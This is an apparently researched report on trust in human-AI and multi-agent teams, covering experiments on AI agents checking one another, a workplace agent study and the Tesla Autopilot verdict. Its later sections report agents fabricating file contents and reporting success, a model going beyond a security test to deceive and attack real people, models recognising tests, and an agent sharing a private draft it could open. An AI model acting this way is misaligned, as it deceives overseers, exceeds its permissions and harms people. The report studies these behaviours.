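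The researchers also measured how far the two people's ratings diverged, which an average doesn't show. If one person rates an agent at 90 out of 100 and the other at 30, the average is 60, the same as if both had said 60, but the first pair may argue about whether to use the agent at all. Nols, Ulfert-Blank and Parush, in *Trust Dispersion and Effective Human-AI Collaboration*, also argue that this spread matters for understanding a team's performance.

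Members of teams that finished faster trusted their team more and agreed more closely in their trust ratings. They also communicated more effectively, and the two people on each team communicated in more similar ways. Unreliable agents could explain much of this pattern, because they slow a team down and give its members less reason to trust it, so these results do not show that agreement made teams faster.

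The pairing of a reliable agent with a weaker one shows the benefit of judging agents separately. Suppose a team has 12 blocks to move and each attempt takes a minute. The reliable agent always succeeds, and the weaker one succeeds on half its attempts. If the team gives eight blocks to the reliable agent and four to the weaker one, both finish in about eight minutes. A team that trusts them equally and gives them six each needs about 12 minutes, because the weaker agent takes that long to move its six. A team that stops using the weaker agent also needs 12 minutes.

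The agents in this experiment followed fixed rules, and a person could see whether a block had arrived. Failures in office work are often less obvious, so team members may disagree for longer about which agents are any good.

People may also apply different standards to human and AI teammates. Purdue University's *New Paper on Leaders' Trust in HAT Presented at CHI 2026* (2026) summarises an experiment in which a human leader directed one person and two agents in a similar task. Low ability reduced leaders' trust in the agents, and low integrity reduced it even more, while their trust in people stayed stable. In interviews, leaders said they trusted people somewhat from the start because people can adapt, but judged agents mainly on efficiency and obedience. The experiment varied the agents' qualities, so the stable trust in people does not prove a double standard, but the leaders' explanations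 are better evidence of one.

### Whether one agent's failure lowers trust in the others

When people judge each part of a system by its own record, researchers call this component-specific trust. With system-wide trust, a failure in one part changes how much people trust the rest.

The first experiments suggested that people trust each part of a system separately. In the early 1990s, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, one of which sometimes failed. Trust in that subsystem could change without affecting trust in the other two. Later experiments mostly found the opposite. Keller and Rice, in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 people monitor two gauges during a simulated drone flight, with a separate automated aid for each gauge. Participants tended to treat the two aids as one unit, so an unreliable aid lowered their trust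 in a reliable one.

*What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes follow-up experiments that found the same effect with four gauges and with eight, even when only one aid was unreliable. False alarms spread distrust more than missed warnings did. Rice and colleagues then asked 94 people to imagine a flight. Those whose flight included oxygen masks dropping by mistake reported less trust in the masks and in other devices on the aircraft, such as the autopilot and landing gear. A second survey, of 120 people, found a similar effect when a rental car's low-fuel light came on with the tank almost full.

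Rice and colleagues tested whether traits such as age, income and familiarity with automation predicted this loss of trust. The only predictor they found was how negatively people felt when automation failed, which accounted for about a fifth of the variation in trust lost in the working devices.

Spillover, in which one agent's failure lowers trust in another, is sometimes reasonable. Airline passengers who find faulty oxygen masks might reasonably suspect that the airline has neglected the landing gear too. AI agents often have more in common than those parts do, because many run on the same model. Suppose a team thinks there is a 10% chance that the model behind two of its agents has a flaw that makes each agent fail on 20% of tasks instead of 2%. Before seeing any failures, the team should expect each agent to fail on 3.8% of tasks. After the first agent fails once, the chance that the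 model is flawed rises to about 53%, and the team should expect the second agent to fail on about 11% of its tasks. If the agents had nothing in common, the first agent's failure would be no reason to doubt the second.

The way a product presents its agents can also affect how people judge them. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, had 82 students control the lights in four rooms of a simulated house. Some had one voice assistant for all the rooms, and others had a different assistant for each room, each with its own name and voice. Everything worked for the first 12 trials. For the next 48, the living-room lights worked only 60% of the time. The table shows average trust out of 100.

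| | All rooms reliable | Living room unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| One voice: living room | 47 | 21 |
| One voice: other rooms | 46 | 65 |
| Four voices: living room | 45 | 24 |
| Four voices: other rooms | 45 | 42 |

With four voices, only trust in the living room changed significantly. Lopez and colleagues conclude that separate voices encouraged component-specific trust. But with one voice, trust in the other rooms rose, whereas in the earlier experiments a failure had lowered trust in the parts that worked. Those rooms never failed, so a trust level of 65 fits their performance better than 42. The students with four voices judged the rooms separately but not more accurately. The number of voices did not significantly affect how often students used the assistants.

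A company that gives each of its AI agents a name and a voice might encourage people to judge the agents separately, even when they share a model and its flaws. A team would be better off knowing which model each agent runs on.

Purdue University's *New Paper on Individual Trust Bias Published in Human Factors* (2026) summarises a newer experiment by Chung and Yang, in which people rated one agent in the presence of another. For some people, trust in one agent moved towards their trust in the other. For a smaller number it moved away, and some showed no bias. An average can hide these differences. If one agent fails, half a team might then trust the other agent 10 points less while the other half trusts it 10 points more. The team's average trust in that agent would stay the same, but its members would now disagree about the agent even though its behaviour hadn't changed.

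### An agent that joined more than 20 teams

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, reports what happened when established teams at a large technology company added an AI agent. Over five months, more than 20 teams used Team Agent, which had its own account in their chats, documents and bug trackers. It remembered each team's work and could act without being asked, for example by filing a bug after reading a conversation. Researchers who had not built the agent interviewed 17 people from 11 teams in June and July 2026.

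Some participants found the AI agent very useful. It recovered a design document that had been lost in a chat for a month, and it found a bug using an approach that one participant thought no human would have tried. In a channel with 1,500 members, it persuaded two people who were dominating the conversation to move to a side thread.

But Team Agent often broke unwritten rules. It treated old notes in shared folders as current, which one participant described as "overconfidently talking about it like it's the law of the land". It mistook differences between versions of documents for contradictions and left so many comments that developers spent part of a morning dealing with them. It tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs. When somebody asked how a colleague's poster was going, it posted a link to the unfinished file, which the colleague had not wanted anyone to see yet. Team Agent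 had permission to open the file, but a person would probably have realised that this did not mean they could share it.

The agent also misread how people talk to each other. During a lively debate it offered to arrange a meeting, and people had to turn it down even though none of them had asked for one. It privately criticised someone's language after taking a sarcastic joke seriously. One participant described a "bystander effect" in the team chat. When somebody asked for help and the agent responded, colleagues assumed the problem was being dealt with, though the agent was not helping.

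These mistakes changed how people used their own workspaces. Some people felt watched, and one felt they had to be positive all the time in case the agent complained. Others moved sensitive conversations, such as those about hiring, to chats without the agent. This gives a team back some privacy, but the agent has less information about the team's work and may make more mistakes of the same kind.

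People were more patient with the agent when they felt they had chosen to adopt it. One person who felt it had been "thrust upon us" disliked its interruptions from the start. Another did not remember anyone agreeing to private messages from it, although the developers had made these opt-in. Team administrators set up the list of people the agent could message, so some people may not have been given that choice.

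Several participants wanted the agent to earn its independence, as a new employee does. One team gave it only low-stakes tasks inside its own chat, where people could correct its mistakes. But a participant noted that the agent was very good at some things and very bad at others, which is rare in people. An agent that debugs reliably might still post someone's unfinished poster, so the team would have to give it independence one type of task at a time.

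The interviews cannot show how common any of these problems were. The researchers chose people with both good and bad opinions of the agent, and four of the 17 participants had used it for only a week. All worked at one company where people are used to trying new AI. The researchers did not check whether people wrote less in the team chats, as one participant suspected, though the agent's records of more than 41,000 messages could help answer that.

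### Agents that stand in for a colleague

Team Agent had an identity of its own. *From Role to Person* (Andersson and Elmqvist, 2026) instead discusses "twin agents", which represent a particular employee when that person is away. A twin agent draws on what the employee knows and how they think and communicate, but it should never pretend to be the employee or take actions on their behalf.

Suppose Priya is on leave, and her twin agent surprises a colleague by telling him that she would oppose delaying a product launch. Andersson and Elmqvist describe three possible explanations, which the colleague can't tell apart. The agent's information about Priya may be incomplete, perhaps because it includes nothing about her views on delays. The language model may have made up her view or produced the answer it predicted he would like. Or the agent may be right, and the colleague doesn't know Priya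 as well as he thought.

He may also hesitate to question the answer, because doubting the agent can seem like doubting Priya. If he acts on a view she never held, he may blame her for it. Both problems come from presenting the agent as her representative, so they could arise even if the model rarely made mistakes.

Andersson and Elmqvist argue that colleagues cannot learn when such an agent is likely to be wrong, because they have no independent way to know the real person's views. That seems too strong, since Priya can review the agent's answers when she comes back. If she reviewed 60 of them and found nothing wrong, the upper bound on the agent's error rate would be about 5%. But the review would take some of the time the agent was supposed to save her, and her views might change before the next launch.

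Andersson and Elmqvist propose that the agent separate what Priya wrote from what it has inferred, and link to the source. A colleague could then read her project brief and decide whether it supports the answer. Team Agent's trouble with old notes suggests that the source also needs a date and a note on whether it is still current. Andersson and Elmqvist identified these problems while designing a system and have not yet tested their proposals with users.

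### When teammates want different things

The National Academies chapter points out that most research on trust in teams and AI assumes that everyone shares a goal. The chapter's model of trust, taken from work by Chiou and Lee, covers only two partners and doesn't address how distrust might spread through a larger group. The committee was concerned mainly with military operations, where goals can diverge as the situation changes. For example, a squadron leader may make sensible local decisions that conflict with another unit's needs.

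When an AI agent serves several people whose needs compete, some of them may distrust it even though it is performing well. Suppose a logistics agent sends one unit's fuel to another unit that needs it more. The leader of the first unit sees only that the fuel has not arrived. A record of the agent's past accuracy would not help the leader much, because the leader needs to know whose needs the agent was weighing and who decided that the other unit should come first.

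Office teams have smaller conflicts of this kind. When Team Agent shared the unfinished poster, it helped the person who had asked about it but disadvantaged the person making it. It was also unclear who was in charge of the agent. One participant compared it to an intern taking instructions from nine people. If one person asks for fewer messages and another for more reminders, the agent cannot satisfy both.

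The committee recommends studying directability, the ability to influence a partner's behaviour and be influenced in return. It argues that people need this as well as explanations. A participant in the Team Agent study described an agent without it, which agreed to a request to respond less often, though nothing showed whether the request had changed anything in its memory.

### What an agent would have to show its team

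An agent that works for several people would first have to show who it is acting for. A note beside each action could name the person who asked for it, or show that the agent acted on its own initiative. In the fuel example, the note would at least tell the first unit's leader who to call. The organisation would also have to decide whose instruction takes priority when two people disagree, because the agent can only display an order of authority that somebody has set.

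An agent would also have to show what it did. The Team Agent study found that ordinary office software is designed for people, who can explain their edits and undo their mistakes. When the agent made a series of wrong changes to a shared document, the team could not easily separate them from everyone else's edits and reverse them. The researchers recommend marking an agent's actions and making them reversible. In the refund example, a record of the agents' actions would include the first agent's summary, so the employee could see whether the purchase date was lost there or in the second agent's draft. In a chat, an agent could state whether it had taken on a request for help or only noted it, so colleagues would know whether the person still needed them.

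Finally, the agent would have to show what it is unsure of. In an experiment by Bobko, Hirshfield and Eloy, greater transparency about an agent was associated with better-calibrated trust and a lower workload. In a team, the warning also has to reach the person who acts on the result. If the first agent flags that it could not find the date of purchase, but the second agent leaves this out of its draft, the employee will approve a confident-sounding reply without knowing that the date was never found.

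All this information could distract teams that already complain about too many comments. Most of it could stay in a record that people open when something goes wrong, with the agent interrupting only when somebody has to make a decision. Some of it should not be visible to everyone. For example, a note explaining that the agent acted on a request from a managers' private chat could reveal what the managers were discussing. Team Agent's developers prevented leaks from one-to-one conversations by not letting the agent use them in the group. Some participants then found it less useful, because it could no longer act on what they had told it in confidence, as a tactful human colleague would.

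## AI agents that decide whether to check one another

In the refund example, the second agent could have caught the mistake by comparing the first agent's summary with the customer's complaint. But if agents reread everything their teammates read, splitting the job among them saves little. People rarely watch these handovers, so the agents often have to decide for themselves what to check. Two experiments from 2026 tested how language models make that decision.

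### A game in which checking costs a coin

In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) put four agents in a simulated escape room. To get out, one of them has to submit a four-part password. Each part is the answer to a simple arithmetic puzzle. Each agent starts with the answer to one puzzle. For the other three, it can see which agents have endorsed an answer but not the answer itself.

Each agent starts with four coins. In each round it can pass, pay a coin to see a teammate's puzzle and solve it, or volunteer a password made up partly of answers it hasn't seen. If the password is right, every surviving agent escapes; if it is wrong, the volunteer dies. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. An agent's score is the number of coins it has left if it escapes and zero if it dies.

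Three of the agents run on the model that Chen is testing. The fourth, D, follows a script that determines which games it answers wrongly. Nobody tells the other agents when D is wrong, so they have to infer it, either from a volunteer's death or from a different answer endorsed by an agent that solved D's puzzle. The agents then play again with new puzzles and a summary of the earlier games.

### Trust as a fall in checking

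Chen judged how much the models trusted D by whether they checked its answers, rather than by asking them. Behavior is better evidence here because an agent that submits D's answer unchecked stakes its own survival on it. But a simple count of checks would mislead, because some models check far more than others before they know anything about their teammates. With no memory of earlier games, three agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash made 6.2 checks per game between them, while three running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini made 1.9.

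Chen therefore compared each model with and without memory of earlier games. The rules were the same in both cases, and D answered correctly. If the agents with memory check less, the reason must be something they remember, and Chen measures trust by how much less they check. Strictly speaking, this is reliance, since it shows what an agent does, and Chen makes no claim about what goes on inside the models.

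The table shows checks per game by the three agents together, counting only games in which D was right.

| Model | No memory | Memory, D always right | Change | Memory, D wrong in first game only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | −73% | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | −58% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | −85% | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | −76% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | −41% | 2.3 |
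| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | −8% | 5.2 |

The four more capable models cut their checking by roughly 60% to 85% when D was reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. The result for GPT-5.4-mini is unclear, because Chen reports the fall as statistically significant in the main table and as not significant in the appendix.

Trust formed quickly, with the capable models checking at close to their lowest rate after three games with a reliable D. Three correct answers in a row are weak evidence of reliability, since a partner that is wrong 63% of the time would still get three right in a row 5% of the time. The easy puzzles also gave the agents reason for confidence, but agents without memory had equally easy puzzles and checked much more.

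These figures cover checks on every teammate, so they don't measure trust in D alone. One Opus agent explained that earlier games had established "a perfectly reliable coordination pattern" in which everyone escaped in a single round. Part of the fall in checks probably reflects trust in the other copies of the same model and a routine the team had learned.

### What the agents did after D failed

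A single failure in the first game made most of the capable models trust D less than they otherwise would have. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked about as much as it did with no memory, even though D was right in the next ten games. Opus and GPT-5.1 checked less than they did with no memory but more than they did without the failure. Chen also counts Sonnet in this group, but the failure made no visible difference to its rate, which was 2.19 checks per game after the failure and 2.20 without one.

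The models also differed in whom they checked. GPT-5.1 aimed 7% of its checks at D when it had no memory and 48% after the early failure. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 3% to 28%. Opus and Sonnet stayed at about 25%, which Chen describes as rechecking the whole team. An agent that rechecks everyone spends coins on teammates that did nothing wrong, much as people in the gauge experiments came to doubt a reliable aid because another had failed.

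However, Opus and Sonnet singled out D once the evidence was stronger. When D failed in the first two games, Opus aimed 53% of its checks at D and Sonnet aimed 57%.

The timing of the failures also mattered. When D failed in games 1 and 5 instead of games 1 and 2, D's share of the checks was only 37% for Opus and 24% for Sonnet, though the total number of checks was about the same. D had two failures on its record from game 6 onwards in both versions, so an agent that only counted failures would have been equally wary of D from then on. Chen suggests that the agents carry D's record forward as a compressed story, and that two failures in a row make a clearer story than two separate ones.

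That may be sensible, since failures in a row can point to a lasting fault, such as a bad update, while scattered ones look more like chance. Some of the gap also comes from games 2 to 4, when D had failed only once in the version with separated failures. The effect is less consistent than Chen's summary implies. When D failed in games 4 and 5, after three good games, Opus aimed an average of only 27% of its checks at D, though that average includes the games before D had failed, and Opus checked more overall, at 2.5 per game.

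### Why the most suspicious agents died

GPT-5.1's agents finished with the most coins whatever D did, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's finished with the fewest. When D sometimes failed, each Flash agent spent nearly two of its four coins on checks, and only 44% of Flash agents survived. Of those that died, 99% died because nobody had volunteered and 1% because they had submitted a wrong password. The lack of a volunteer was the main cause of death for every model, but it accounted for only 68% of deaths among GPT-5.1's agents.

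Chen concludes that requiring AI agents to check each other as much as possible would not make a system safe. That seems right wherever delay does harm, but the game's payoffs favour this conclusion. If an agent with four coins is ready to volunteer and doubts only D's answer, which has a probability p of being wrong, it keeps 4 × (1 − p) coins on average by volunteering at once and at most three by checking first. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if p is above 25%, and the true threshold is higher because a check uses up a round in which the agent might be the one eliminated. D was wrong in at most three of 11 games, or 27%. Cautious agents would do better if a wrong password killed the whole team.

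Some of the deaths may also have causes other than distrust. A volunteer gets nothing extra for a correct password, so each agent is better off if a teammate takes the risk. Agents that hold back for this reason die in the same way as agents that doubt their teammates. Flash was also one of the two smaller models, and may have decided badly for reasons unrelated to trust.

Among the other models, no approach was best in every case. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 3.8 coins when D was reliable but 1.9 when D failed in the first two games. Sonnet's average fell only from 3.1 to 2.7. An organisation choosing between them would need to know how often its other agents fail.

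The samples were small. Each model played five series of games with a reliable D and ten series for each pattern of failures, and Chen treats the differences between models as descriptive. The companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

### Calculating how much to check

Chen's experiment shows how much an agent's checking changes, but not whether it changes by the right amount. D followed a script, so it had no failure rate for an agent to estimate correctly. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) built a benchmark in October with right answers. It has 324 scenarios, each with three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, test a partner, help it or take over. The instructions state the costs and the rules of chance, so Chu and Huang could calculate the best action at every point.

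The best action is the one with the lowest expected total cost. This is the cost an agent should expect now, plus the average cost of the decisions still to come if it makes them as well as possible. In symbols,

Q(h, a) = E[c | h, a] + Σ P(o | h, a) × V(h, a, o).

Here h is everything the agent knows so far, a is the action it is considering, and E[c | h, a] is the expected immediate cost. The sum runs over every result o the agent might then see, and P(o | h, a) is the chance of seeing it. V is the lowest expected cost of the decisions that remain after that result, and it is zero after the third decision. The agent should pick the action with the smallest Q.

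One scenario shows how the formula works. An agent has to complete a job of type X, then one of type Y, then another X. It can delegate each job to a partner for free or pay for a backup that guarantees success. For each type of job, there is a 70% chance that the partner is good at it. A good partner succeeds 90% of the time and a bad one 30%, so the overall chance of success is 72%. After the first job, a software change may alter the partner's ability at X.

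A failure on the first job costs 4, so delegating it costs 0.28 × 4 = 1.12 on average, compared with 1.80 for the backup. The result also helps the agent decide whether to delegate the last job, where a failure costs 12 and the backup costs 3.50. If the partner succeeded at the first X job, delegating the last one has an expected cost of 3.18, which is less than the backup. If the partner failed, the expected cost of delegating is 5.88, so the agent should buy the backup. The last job then costs 0.72 × 3.18 + 0.28 × 3.50 = 3.27 on average.

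An agent that buys the backup for the first job learns nothing about the partner, and its best choice for the last job is to buy the backup again for 3.50. So delegating the first job saves 0.68 immediately and another 0.23 through what the agent learns.

The partner's result on the Y job should not affect the last decision, because its abilities at X and Y are independent. Chu and Huang included five pairs of cases in which the models should have made the same choice despite a difference in the evidence or rules. Five of the seven models they tested got all five pairs right, and the other two got four. People often fail to separate evidence in this way, though they usually aren't told which parts of a system are independent.

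### Checks that cannot change a decision

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 96.9% of the scenarios without a mistake, while Qwen3.8 27B, a smaller Chinese model, completed 56.5%. The table also shows how the models handled information. In 74 scenarios, they could pay to test one of two partners before one of them came up for possible replacement. The test was worthwhile in 42 scenarios and a waste of money in the other 32. In another 15 scenarios, the best first choice cost slightly more up front but taught the agent something useful.

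| Model | Scenarios without a mistake | Bought a needless test (of 32) | Skipped a worthwhile test (of 42) | Paid more at first to learn (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 0 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 4 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 8 | 0 |
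| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 5 | 3 |

The percentages partly reflect formatting, because an answer the scoring software could not read ended the scenario and counted as a mistake. At least 41 of DeepSeek's 77 mistakes must have been of this kind.

Six of the seven models bought unnecessary tests, 108 in all. Of these, 61 would have been worthless even if they had been free, because their results could not improve any later decision.

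Other tests had some value, but less than they cost. In one scenario, an archive team can test a junior source for a fee of 0.30. The result lowers later costs by 0.046 on average, so buying the test wastes about 0.25 and raises the expected total cost from 10.009 to 10.262. Only Sol skipped it. The waste is only about 2.5% of the total, but an agent with this habit would incur it each time. The habit would also be hard to spot from the outside, because the agent's other decisions can be sound. Gemini bought the test, saw a good result and then made the best choice at every later step.

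Chu and Huang also found that some models reacted to evidence in the right direction but paid for too much protection. In one case, the cheapest option is to keep a partner on its basic contract if its first job passes a quality check and move it to a more expensive performance contract if the job fails. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance contract after a pass and a still more expensive contract that guaranteed the result after a failure. Chen's measure would show that both models respond to a partner's record, but not that they overpaid in both situations.

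Poor estimates of a partner's reliability explain only some of the mistakes. Chu and Huang reran the models on 24 scenarios with the exact probabilities that followed from the evidence. GPT-6 Luna corrected four decisions but got three wrong that it had previously got right, and Haiku corrected six but made five new mistakes. Even with correct probabilities, these models had trouble making sensible choices.

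### Learning about a partner from ordinary work

An agent can also learn about its partners by giving them work and seeing how it turns out. In one scenario with three decisions, two advisers recommend different shipping routes. Reserving both routes has an expected immediate cost of 1.837, slightly less than the 1.860 for following one adviser. But an agent that reserves both learns only whether at least one route worked, while an agent that follows one adviser learns whether that adviser was right. Over all three decisions, following one adviser costs less, at 8.68 compared with 9.28 for reserving both.

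Sonnet took the immediate saving in 14 of the 15 scenarios of this kind, and Haiku took it in all 15. Seven of the scenarios had a counterpart in which the agent could buy the information as an explicit audit, and Sonnet bought it all seven times. In the original seven, where it could have learned from the work itself, it never did. A manager who saw only how often Sonnet bought tests would think it thorough, though it missed cheaper ways to get the same information.

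Several models also misjudged which partner to help. In an assembly task, an agent could raise one partner's chance of success from 69% to 85%, or another's from 55% to 78%, for the same fee. Sonnet helped the second partner, whose chance of success rose more. But the first partner's work mattered more to the finished product, and helping it would have lowered the expected total cost to 12.4 instead of 14.3.

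Chu and Huang did not let the models use tools. Because the benchmark supplied all the numbers, an agent that could write a short program might have found the best action exactly, as the researchers did. In real work, an agent usually isn't told how likely its partner is to be good at a job or how bad a mistake would be. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of how well models reason from known odds than of how well they would judge a new colleague. Each model also played each scenario only once.

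### Partners that hide failures or have other aims

Neither experiment included a partner that could deceive in ways the rules didn't describe. D's wrong answers served no purpose. Some of Chu and Huang's partners worked harder under one contract than another, but the instructions explained how those partners would respond.

Real agents sometimes conceal their failures. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave 11 widely used agents ordinary tasks with obstacles in the way, and found that all of them deceived without being asked or encouraged to. For example, an agent that could not download a file might make up its contents, save the invented file and report success. In Chen's game, any agent could expose a wrong answer by spending a coin and solving the puzzle again. But an agent that receives an invented file may have nothing to compare it with, so it would have to find out where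 the file came from.

A partner with a hidden aim is even harder to guard against, because it can choose when to fail. *Detection of adversarial intent in Human-AI teams using LLMs* (2026) cites research on simpler cooperating agents finding that one hidden adversary could substantially reduce a team's performance. In Chen's setup, an adversary could answer correctly for three games, when the capable models had nearly stopped checking, and then give a wrong answer when it would do the most damage.

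The checking rule offers some protection because it requires a longer clean record when more is at stake. But it assumes that the partner fails at random, and an adversary's perfect record on small jobs doesn't predict what it will do with a large one. Agents should therefore keep checking the work that could do the most harm, however good their partner's record is.

A skilled agent may also lack integrity, even if its only aim is to finish its task. In a July 2026 cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task and tried to deceive and attack real people, though AISI (2026) reported in October that this caused no real-world harm. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation and found that the model often attacked even in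 cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A teammate that had judged the model by the quality of its work, or by its answers to questions about right and wrong, would have had no warning of this behaviour.

### Agents that can tell they are in a test

A test of trustworthiness is less informative if the agent recognises the test and behaves differently. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models records of conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Given one record of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models in Chen's game, did best. Chu and Huang told their models in the instructions that they were in a "controlled collaboration decision experiment".

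Models sometimes behave the same when they recognise a test, but evaluators cannot count on this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models that mentioned being tested behaved much as they otherwise would have. However, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess one model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable. In the simulations by Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often than Mythos 5 but were more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested, so the researchers could not say how much the models had really improved.

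This problem probably affects tests of honesty more than tests of checking. A model that recognises a test of its conduct may be able to infer which behaviour its makers want to see, but it has no obvious reason to disguise how it spends coins in a game. Operators can also use agents' logs, which record who checks whom, to see whether agents that checked each other carefully in a test also do so in ordinary work. Chen suggests monitoring these logs for changes.

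## Who answers when trust fails: the Tesla Autopilot verdict and European law

An agent's logs may show that it failed to check a teammate's work, but the agent cannot pay compensation or lose its job. If someone is hurt, a court or regulator has to decide which people or organisations are responsible. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida jury divided responsibility between a driver who trusted a machine too much and the company that made it.

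### Two accounts of a crash

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that keeps the car in its lane, adjusts its speed and warns of collisions. Drivers are supposed to stay attentive while using it, but McGee dropped his phone. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025) reports that the car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and rammed a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

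McGee told the jury that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected the car to warn him and brake if it detected something ahead. But according to Expert Institute, a company that supplies expert witnesses, he had pressed the accelerator to exceed the speed limit just before the crash, and this disabled the cruise control's braking.

Benavides's family and Angulo accepted that McGee had been negligent, but argued that Tesla had encouraged drivers to overtrust the system. Their lead lawyer said that even the name "Autopilot" showed a willingness to mislead people (Michigan Public, 2025). They also objected that Tesla let people use the system on roads it was not designed for and did not switch it off as soon as a driver stopped paying attention.

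Tesla argued that the driver alone was at fault. It said throughout that Autopilot was never meant to replace a driver's judgement and attention, although the law firm Hanson Bridgett notes that Tesla's own descriptions of the features made bold claims. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that McGee had driven through the same junction 30 or 40 times without crashing, and that the dropped phone must therefore have caused the crash.

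That argument is weaker than it sounds. McGee was presumably watching the road on those earlier trips, so they show only that he and the car could handle the junction together. A driver can make many safe trips this way and still know very little about what the car would do alone.

### How the jury divided responsibility

In August 2025, after a three-week trial, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. According to The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash*, the jury held Tesla's technology partly to blame because it enabled McGee to take his eyes off the road and then failed to warn him that the road was ending. Tesla had to pay only its share of the compensation but all of the punitive damages, which punish a defendant's conduct.

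| | Jury's award | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides's parents | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $242.6 million |

Punitive damages make up 82% of the award against Tesla. Without them, Tesla would have owed about $43 million for its third of the blame, less than the $60 million that the plaintiffs had offered to accept, according to Fortune (2025). McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately.

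The size of the punitive award is still in dispute. Tesla says a pre-trial agreement limits it to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, which would reduce the total to about $172 million. The plaintiffs say the limit is three times the full $129 million in compensation, or $387 million, which is higher than the punitive award.

In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, which she said the evidence "more than supports" (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. A coalition led by the Chamber argues that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia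 also want the court to reverse the judgment. If it does not, Electrek reports, they want it to cut the punitive damages to three times the net compensation, or about $128 million. If the court only cuts the damages, the jury's finding that Tesla was one-third responsible will stand.

Most such cases never produce a public finding of this kind. In September 2026, Tesla settled a suit over a Model S that hit a fire engine in California in 2023 with Autopilot on, killing the driver. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) that the terms are confidential. Accountability requires a company both to bear the consequences of a failure and to explain it publicly, but a settlement like this can impose the consequences without requiring the explanation.

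### Blaming the nearest human

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes a danger relevant to McGee's share of the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest person can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, even if they had little real control. This protects the technology and the company behind it.

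One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who were used to letting the autopilot fly, suddenly had to take over in confusing conditions, and much of the blame fell on them.

McGee got most of the blame too, but he had far more control than those pilots. He could have left the phone where it fell or kept to the speed limit. His 67% share of the blame therefore looks more like a judgement of what he did than a moral crumple zone. The jury also assigned 33% to Tesla for decisions the company had made, which counters Elish's worry.

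The case shows that this can happen, provided the finding of liability survives the appeal. But it is poor evidence that this usually happens, because Tesla crash cases rarely reach a jury. Fortune noted before the trial that such suits are often dismissed or settled.

Moral crumple zones may be more likely in the workplace. Suppose a firm has an employee approve every action its AI agents take. If approval becomes a habit, as it did for many of Anthropic's testers, it gives the firm little protection from errors, but the firm can always blame the employee for them.

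### Whether anyone is responsible at all

The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised nearly the opposite worry in *The responsibility gap* (2004). We normally hold people responsible only for what they could foresee and control. But a machine that learns from experience may do things that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted. Matthias argued that blaming either of them would then be unfair, so nobody is responsible for the harm.

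The Florida jury found two parties responsible, but its verdict could not have revealed a gap in responsibility, because jurors who divide up fault have to make the percentages add to 100. A court can also make someone pay without deciding whether that person deserves moral blame.

The case was not a hard test of Matthias's argument either. The plaintiffs complained about the system's name, the roads where it worked and how it handled distracted drivers, all of which people at Tesla had decided. People could foresee that some drivers would look away without predicting what a learning machine would do. The argument is stronger when an AI agent does something nobody asked for.

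### The case for holding the user responsible

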